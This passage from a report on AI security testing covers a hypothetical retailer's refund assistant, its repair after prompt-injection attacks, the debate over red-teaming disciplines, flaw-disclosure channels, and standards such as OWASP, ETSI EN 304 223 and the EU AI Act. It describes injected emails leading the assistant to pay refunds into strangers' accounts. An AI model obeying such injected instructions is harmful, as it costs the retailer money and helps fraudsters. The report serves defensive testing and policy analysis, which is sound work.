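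The repair to the payment code worked. Because the repair is ordinary code, the developers can confirm this by reading it, which is better evidence than 800 attempts without a loss.

The retailer also has to measure how much usefulness it has lost. Before the repairs, the assistant settled 410 of 500 genuine claims (82%) without help from staff. Afterwards it settled 305 (61%). If the shop receives 1,000 claims a week and each one takes a member of staff three minutes, the repairs add about 10 hours of work:

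1,000 × (0.82 − 0.61) × 3 minutes = 630 minutes

Fraudsters can still make false claims of up to £20 and receive the money on their own cards. But with the monthly cap, stealing £96,000 in a month would take 960 customer accounts, all with real purchases. The retailer might reasonably accept the remaining risk and watch for groups of similar claims.

Srivastava and colleagues advise repeating a red-teaming exercise regularly, especially after a structural change to the application. For the retailer, that includes a new model, new instructions, a new tool or a new source of documents. Suppliers don't always tell users when they change a model, so the retailer should ask for a version that won't change, if the supplier offers one. The retailer can also run a small set of attacks every night and investigate any sudden change in the results.

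### How well supported these steps are

Among measures to reduce harm, the strongest argument is for limits enforced by ordinary code, though it rests more on logic than on measured losses. If the payment code can't send money to a stranger's account, a prompt injection can't make it do so.

Experiments by CAISI and by Nasr and colleagues provide good support for using repeated and adaptive attacks in tests, but they measured how many weaknesses testers found, not how much crime the testing prevented. Finding more weaknesses reduces harm only if someone fixes them. Checking the judge likewise makes the reported rates more accurate but does not make the system safer.

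The other steps rest mainly on professional judgement. Sinha and colleagues recommend attacker profiles and rules of engagement because these are established practice in cyber security, rather than because an experiment compared tests with and without them. Rating severity by permissions and retesting after every change are sensible for similar reasons. Human approval probably prevents some losses, but how many depends on how carefully people read what they approve.

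### One discipline or two

The retailer's test needed people who could attack a payment system and people who could write injections. Sinha and colleagues believe these skills belong together and that AI red teaming should develop as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Cyber security has established ways to plan tests, imitate attackers, share tools and report flaws. It also adapted to the internet, cloud services and internet-connected devices without splitting into separate professions.

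Their main evidence comes from an earlier review by several of the same researchers, which compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported agreeing rules in advance, scanning the target, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software. The cyber papers covered the stages of a test better. On this evidence, a team from either field would leave part of the refund assistant untested.

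The contrast partly reflects how people label papers. Papers labelled "AI red teaming" nearly always describe attacks on models, because papers about other attacks would be labelled differently. Published papers are also an imperfect guide to what working testers do, since at least some commercial teams already combine traditional security testing with attacks on models. Cobalt's testers report both SQL injection and prompt injection in AI applications, and Microsoft's AI red team exploited an outdated video program.

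Other specialists think cyber security is the wrong model. *AI Red Teaming*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, includes harmful behaviour and misuse in its definition of AI red teaming and says the practice differs fundamentally from traditional security work. Bajema (2024), in *How Red Teaming Goes Wrong in AI*, argues that the most advanced models need a range of strategies, "not just a tool recycled from cybersecurity". Majumdar and colleagues want AI testers to learn from cyber security but admit that its methods may not transfer fully to systems that behave probabilistically and affect society in complicated ways.

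The most detailed objection concerns what happens after someone finds a flaw. In ordinary software, a researcher usually reports it privately, and the details become public after the vendor has had time to fix it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that this process doesn't suit machine learning without major changes. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, while a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. Many cases fall in between.

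This allows bad faith or honest error on both sides. A vendor can reject a valid report by saying that the model's mistakes are within normal limits, which outsiders may be unable to check, and a researcher can present ordinary mistakes as a scandal. If the vendor changes the model in the meantime, it may be impossible to reproduce the problem.

Cattell and colleagues propose that developers publish each model's purpose and limits. Any unexpected behaviour outside that description would count as a flaw, and an independent panel would settle disputes. If a customer reported that the refund assistant had paid one false claim of £15, for example, the panel could compare the payment with the errors the retailer had said to expect.

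Sinha and colleagues reply that AI and software have the same kinds of vulnerabilities even if the systems themselves differ in kind, because an attacker takes the easiest route in. That is a good argument for having one team test the whole refund assistant, but it doesn't help a vendor and a researcher agree on whether a 3% failure rate is a flaw. The testers can therefore come from one discipline even if model flaws and software flaws are reported under different rules.

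### Where to report a flaw

Separate reporting rules for AI already exist, but they are confusing. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Some are bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Google's AI programme defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three, and it sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. OpenAI has one form for security vulnerabilities and another for harmful content. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

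The forms also range from 7 fields to 53. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which version of the model the reporter used and how the reporter reached it, such as through a website or another company's product, but most forms have no standard field for anything beyond the model's name. Someone who finds an attack that works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately.

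Poor coordination can leave known flaws in new products. Sinha and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and reported it to the company, which patched the flaw. Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

Longpre and colleagues have built an open-source form that can send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies. It connects existing channels instead of replacing them. Feedback from 49 experts at 32 organisations shaped the design. That feedback is good evidence of what people want from such a form, but not that the form will lead to faster repairs. Two of Longpre's co-authors work at CERT, a long-established centre for coordinating responses to software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute also employs Sinha and two co-authors of *From Firewalls to Frontiers*,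 so the two camps may be closer in practice than their position papers suggest.

Outside testers also need protection. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading AI companies often don't protect good-faith security research. One of the 22 interviewees said that OpenAI had cut off his laboratory's access because its tests involved harmful content. The retailer should get its model supplier's written permission before anyone sends the first hostile email.

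### When testing becomes a performance

A company can also hire good testers and ignore what they find. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) ask in the subtitle of *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether the practice is a "silver bullet or security theater". Majumdar and colleagues say red teaming is merely a performance unless the organisation tracks the findings, ranks them by risk, repairs what it can, and checks that the repairs haven't caused new problems. They don't expect an organisation to fix every risk, but they do expect it to know which ones it has accepted.

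Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, make the more political criticism that AI companies' testing routines help make safety claims acceptable to the public and regulators, even though the tests can't guarantee that the claims are true. A sample of a model's answers can't prove how it will answer in future. They compare this with ordinary software, where the number of possible paths through a program grows too quickly for anyone to test them all. Ordinary software has the same limit, so the limit is a better argument against treating a test as a guarantee than against testing.

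Public events may be moving away from spectacle. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) compares two contests at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The 2023 contest, which had White House support, invited the public to trick language models. The 2024 contest was less flashy and tried to simulate a realistic evaluation.

Who does the testing also affects whether anyone acts on the results. None of the 22 interviewees had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. The retailer should include someone from its refunds department, who knows how customers cheat and which fixes the staff would accept. It should also decide before the test which results would delay the launch, and give someone outside the product team the authority to enforce that decision. If they agree that a single payment to the wrong account would stop the launch, the product's managers can't decide afterwards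 that 92 such payments are acceptable.

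## Standards and laws on AI security testing

Nobody required the retailer to test its refund assistant. Most published documents on AI security testing either explain how to test or set requirements that organisations are free to ignore. Both legal duties discussed here come from the European Union's AI Act. Only one applies at the end of 2026, and it binds the companies that develop the most advanced models, not the retailers that build assistants with them.

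### Guides that explain how to test

The *AI Testing Guide* comes from OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists best known for its list of the most serious risks in web applications. The guide has 32 test cases: 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for the infrastructure and 5 for the data. It includes separate test cases for direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, disclosure of the system prompt and the limits on an agent's behaviour. Judging by the titles, about ten of the 32 have little to do with attackers and cover matters such as bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). A team with one week for security testing would probably skip those tests.

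In *OWASP AI Testing Guide 2025*, Varun Kumar dates the guide's first version to November 2025 and calls it a "comprehensive standard". Kumar writes for a company that sells security training. The word "standard" is misleading, because an organisation can use some or none of the guide's tests without breaking any rule.

MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attack techniques that NVISO recommends for checking coverage, is also purely a reference. Testers can use it to find techniques they have missed, but they still have to decide how often to try each one and what success rate to accept. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is voluntary too. In December 2025, NIST released a draft "Cyber AI Profile", which adapts its general cyber risk management framework to AI.

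A second OWASP document, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, comes closer to a set of rules. It contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, each worded so that somebody can check it. One is to verify that an agent's identity credentials, such as the keys it uses to log in to other systems, "rotate on a defined schedule". The AISVS is voluntary, but OWASP suggests that buyers refer to individual requirements when they assess suppliers, and a requirement becomes binding if it is included in a signed contract.

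Organisations choose one of three levels. Level 1 is for all AI systems, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that deal with customers or process personal data, so it would suit the refund assistant. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other systems whose operators expect sophisticated attackers.

A March 2026 draft of the chapter on attacks, *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, sets different tests for each level. At Level 1, an organisation keeps a suite of jailbreaks and other hostile prompts and runs it on every model update. At Level 2, it also measures the rate of harmful output automatically and flags any rise beyond a threshold it chooses. Only Level 3 requires adaptive attacks. The draft doesn't specify a number of trials. The closest it comes to a pass mark is another Level 3 requirement, that attackers trying to work out whether a particular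 record was in the training data should do little better than guessing.

OWASP may have changed this wording before releasing version 1.0. If it kept the division between levels, the retailer could reach Level 2 with a static test set, even if an adaptive attacker could easily hijack its assistant.

### The ETSI standard and the UK code

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a technical standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. This one covers deep neural networks, including generative AI, but isn't meant for academics whose systems nobody will deploy.

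The standard grew out of the UK government's voluntary code of practice on AI security, which has the same structure of 13 principles across five stages, from design to disposal. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, published by the British trade association techUK, said the government would soon update the code to match. In July 2026 DSIT still said the update would happen shortly.

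In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. (Authors may not use "must" at all, except in quotations.) An organisation can ignore every "should" and still meet the standard, so the choice of word matters a great deal in the provisions on testing:

| Provision | Who has to act | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Test every model, application and system before releasing it, as part of a security assessment | Developers | Shall |
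| Test before deployment, with the developers' support | System operators | Shall |
| Re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use | Both | Shall |
| Use independent testers whose technical skills suit the system | Both | Should |
| Share test findings with system operators | Developers | Should |
| Treat a major update as a new version and test it again | Developers | Should |

A developer creates or adapts a model or system, and a system operator deploys one. The retailer is both, because it built and runs the refund assistant. Its model supplier is also a developer. A two-person firm that drafts letters on ChatGPT's website is probably only an end-user, so these provisions wouldn't require it to test anything.

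None of the provisions specifies a number of trials, requires testing against an adaptive attacker or sets a pass mark. If one of the retailer's developers sent the assistant 50 well-known prompt injections, once each, and filed the results, the retailer could plausibly claim to have tested it before deployment.

A stricter-looking provision requires developers and system operators to make sure that their systems are designed "to withstand adversarial AI attacks". ETSI can't mean that systems must withstand every attack, because it accepts elsewhere in the standard that AI systems will remain riskier even with controls in place. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a literal reading would rule out every assistant built on a current language model. An assessor therefore has to decide how much resistance is enough, and the standard includes no measure of it.

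Prompt injection barely appears in the document. The introduction mentions the indirect kind, but none of the numbered provisions does. The provision on threat modelling lists three attacks as illustrations: data poisoning, model inversion (working out facts about the training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (working out whether a record was in that data). A retailer that planned its tests from these examples alone would miss prompt injection, the weakness that Cobalt's testers now report most often in AI applications.

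The standard deals better with flaws that nobody can fix. If a developer can't resolve a threat, it must tell the system operator, who must tell end-users. Developers and system operators must also limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs. For the refund assistant, that requirement is probably more useful than the ones on testing, because it would have led the retailer to ask why the model could choose a bank account.

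ETSI refers readers to other documents for detail, including ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy under the principle on threats. For testing, it refers to the OWASP AI Exchange, whose guidance on *AI security testing* lists general steps from setting objectives to rating the risks found. An organisation can ignore these references and still conform. The taxonomy reference is already out of date, because ETSI cites the 2023 edition and NIST issued a new one earlier in 2025. ETSI also has its own implementation guide, the *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

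### The missing assessment

An organisation that wants to prove it meets the standard needs an agreed way to check. ETSI is preparing guidance, TS 104 216, on how to evaluate AI systems against the standard's provisions. The standard, adopted in December 2025, refers to this guidance as if it already existed, but the government said in a written answer to the UK Parliament (2026) on 10 June that it was still working with ETSI to produce the guidance.

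Until the assessment exists, a company that claims to follow the standard is largely judging its own compliance. The assessment could also define "tested", for example by setting a minimum number of attempts, but it is unknown whether it will.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standards, but that deadline didn't require any company to start testing.

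### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a law, so its requirements carry more weight. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery. A refund assistant is unlikely to belong to either group.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change their use, output or performance (text reproduced by the law firm activemind.legal). Providers have to include measures against data poisoning, poisoned components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, but only "where appropriate".

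Article 15 of the EU AI Act describes the condition a system should be in but doesn't prescribe a security test. Article 9, on risk management, does require providers to test high-risk systems against metrics they have set in advance. Article 15 also gives the European Commission a role in working out how to measure accuracy and robustness. That provision doesn't mention cybersecurity, although the phrase "any other relevant performance metrics" might include it.

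Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable or widely used that they could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. These providers must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing".

Adversarial testing isn't necessarily adaptive. A provider could send a fixed list of jailbreaks to its model and call the exercise adversarial. Arguably, this no longer reflects the state of the art, since researchers at the leading developers helped to show how much fixed lists miss. The relevant article of the EU AI Act doesn't settle the point and leaves the details to standards and codes of practice. A provider that follows a European harmonised standard counts as complying with the duties that the standard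 covers. A provider that follows neither such a standard nor an approved code has to convince the Commission that its own method is adequate.

Article 55 also applies only to the model, not to what customers build with it. The supplier of the retailer's model might test thoroughly for systemic risks, such as whether the model helps people make weapons, but those tests would not reveal that the retailer's payment code accepts any bank account.

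Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared both articles with research on machine learning and found shortcomings in each. They hope their analysis will help those writing the harmonised standards. Those standards are important because phrases such as "appropriate level" give a tester nothing to measure.

### Who has to do what, and when

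The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission. The rules for high-risk systems were due to follow from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which are included in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the Commission's website. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

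| Document | Whom it binds | Testing it requires | Who may test | Trials, adaptive attacker or pass mark | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Nobody | None; offers 32 test cases | Anyone | None required | Available |
| MITRE ATLAS | Nobody | None; lists attack techniques | Anyone | None required | Available |
| NIST taxonomy | Nobody | None; explains attacks and defences | Anyone | None required | Available |
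| OWASP AISVS | Nobody, unless a contract includes it | Hostile prompts on every model update (March 2026 draft) | Developers or outside assessors | Adaptive attacks at Level 3 only; no number of trials (draft) | Version 1.0 available |
| ETSI EN 304 223, from the UK code | Nobody, unless a law or contract includes it | A test before release and another before deployment | Anyone; independent testers recommended | None | Published; TS 104 216 unfinished in June |
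| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | No particular security test | Not specified | None | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Documented adversarial testing of the model | Not specified | None | In force since August 2025 |

### The argument over compliance testing

Even a weak requirement would mean more security testing than many organisations do now. A common minimum standard would at least make it awkward to sell an AI product that nobody had tested by trying to attack it.

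Requirements can also create demand for testing. About half of the British AI security providers in DSIT's survey expect legislation to do so. EN 304 223 could have this effect without becoming law, because an organisation that follows it has to check its outside providers and should make sure they follow it too. If one large bank adopted the standard, dozens of small software firms might have to show test results to keep the bank as a customer.

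A requirement can also help testers inside a company, because managers find an outside rule harder to dismiss. This seems to have been true of Apple's App Store rules in the interviews by Ren, Cheon and Li.

The opposing worry is that companies will do whatever satisfies the auditor. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the article into actions that a company can take to demonstrate compliance. Several are yes-or-no items, such as whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". A company could answer yes even if the report showed very poor results. Auditors can use such items to identify companies that haven't tested at all, but not to tell a good test from a poor one.

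In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard warns security chiefs not to treat the AISVS as an annual checklist and wants developers to use it throughout their work. He works for LRQA, which sells AI penetration tests and would profit from more frequent ones, but a yearly test does go out of date quickly if a supplier releases a new model every month.

None of the documents in the table prescribes a yearly test, though. The ETSI standard ties its tests to releases and deployments, and the AISVS draft ties them to model updates. Yearly testing more likely comes from audits and certificates, which organisations often renew on a fixed cycle. ETSI has begun to address this with a specification for *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). The larger gap in EN 304 223 is that it only recommends retesting, and only after a "major" update. A supplier may consider an update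 minor even though it changes how the refund assistant responds to white text.

Running a weak test more often doesn't make it stronger. After its repairs, the retailer could have met a rule on test frequency by rerunning its original 20 emails every night, without learning how often new ones worked. The AISVS draft has this weakness at its first two levels, which require frequent tests but not adaptive ones.

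Legislators could set a pass mark, such as an attack success rate below 1%, but it would mean little unless they also specified the attacks. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini would have passed against the static attack and failed against the adaptive one. But if legislators did specify the attacks, developers could train their models to resist those in particular. It would be more practical to require companies to disclose how many attempts the testers made, whether they revised their attacks, and how often each attack worked, so that customers could judge the test for themselves.

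Zero failures is a realistic standard for ordinary code. For example, the retailer's payment code should never send a refund to a stranger's account. A buyer could put both of these requirements in a supplier's contract without waiting for a law to demand them.

### Evidence that the documents change behaviour

There is little evidence that the UK code or the ETSI standard has had any effect. Half of the 50 AI security providers in DSIT's survey said they refer to the code or the standard when they create or sell services. But these providers were describing their own work, and citing an official document can help them sell it. Their answers don't show whether any customer tested an AI system that it would otherwise have left untested, or whether the tests improved.

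It is too early to tell whether most of these documents have changed how organisations test AI systems. Article 15 doesn't apply yet, version 1.0 of the AISVS is only months old, and nobody can formally assess conformity with EN 304 223 until TS 104 216 is ready. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the leading developers were already attacking their own models and publishing the results before then, so their current testing can't simply be credited to the law.

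The postponement gives researchers a chance to study whether Article 15 increases testing. From December 2027 to August 2028, it will bind providers of Annex III systems but not yet those whose AI is part of an Annex I product. If testing increased only in the first group, the law would be a likely cause. Researchers would need figures from both groups before December 2027, and companies that prepare early would make the effect harder to detect.
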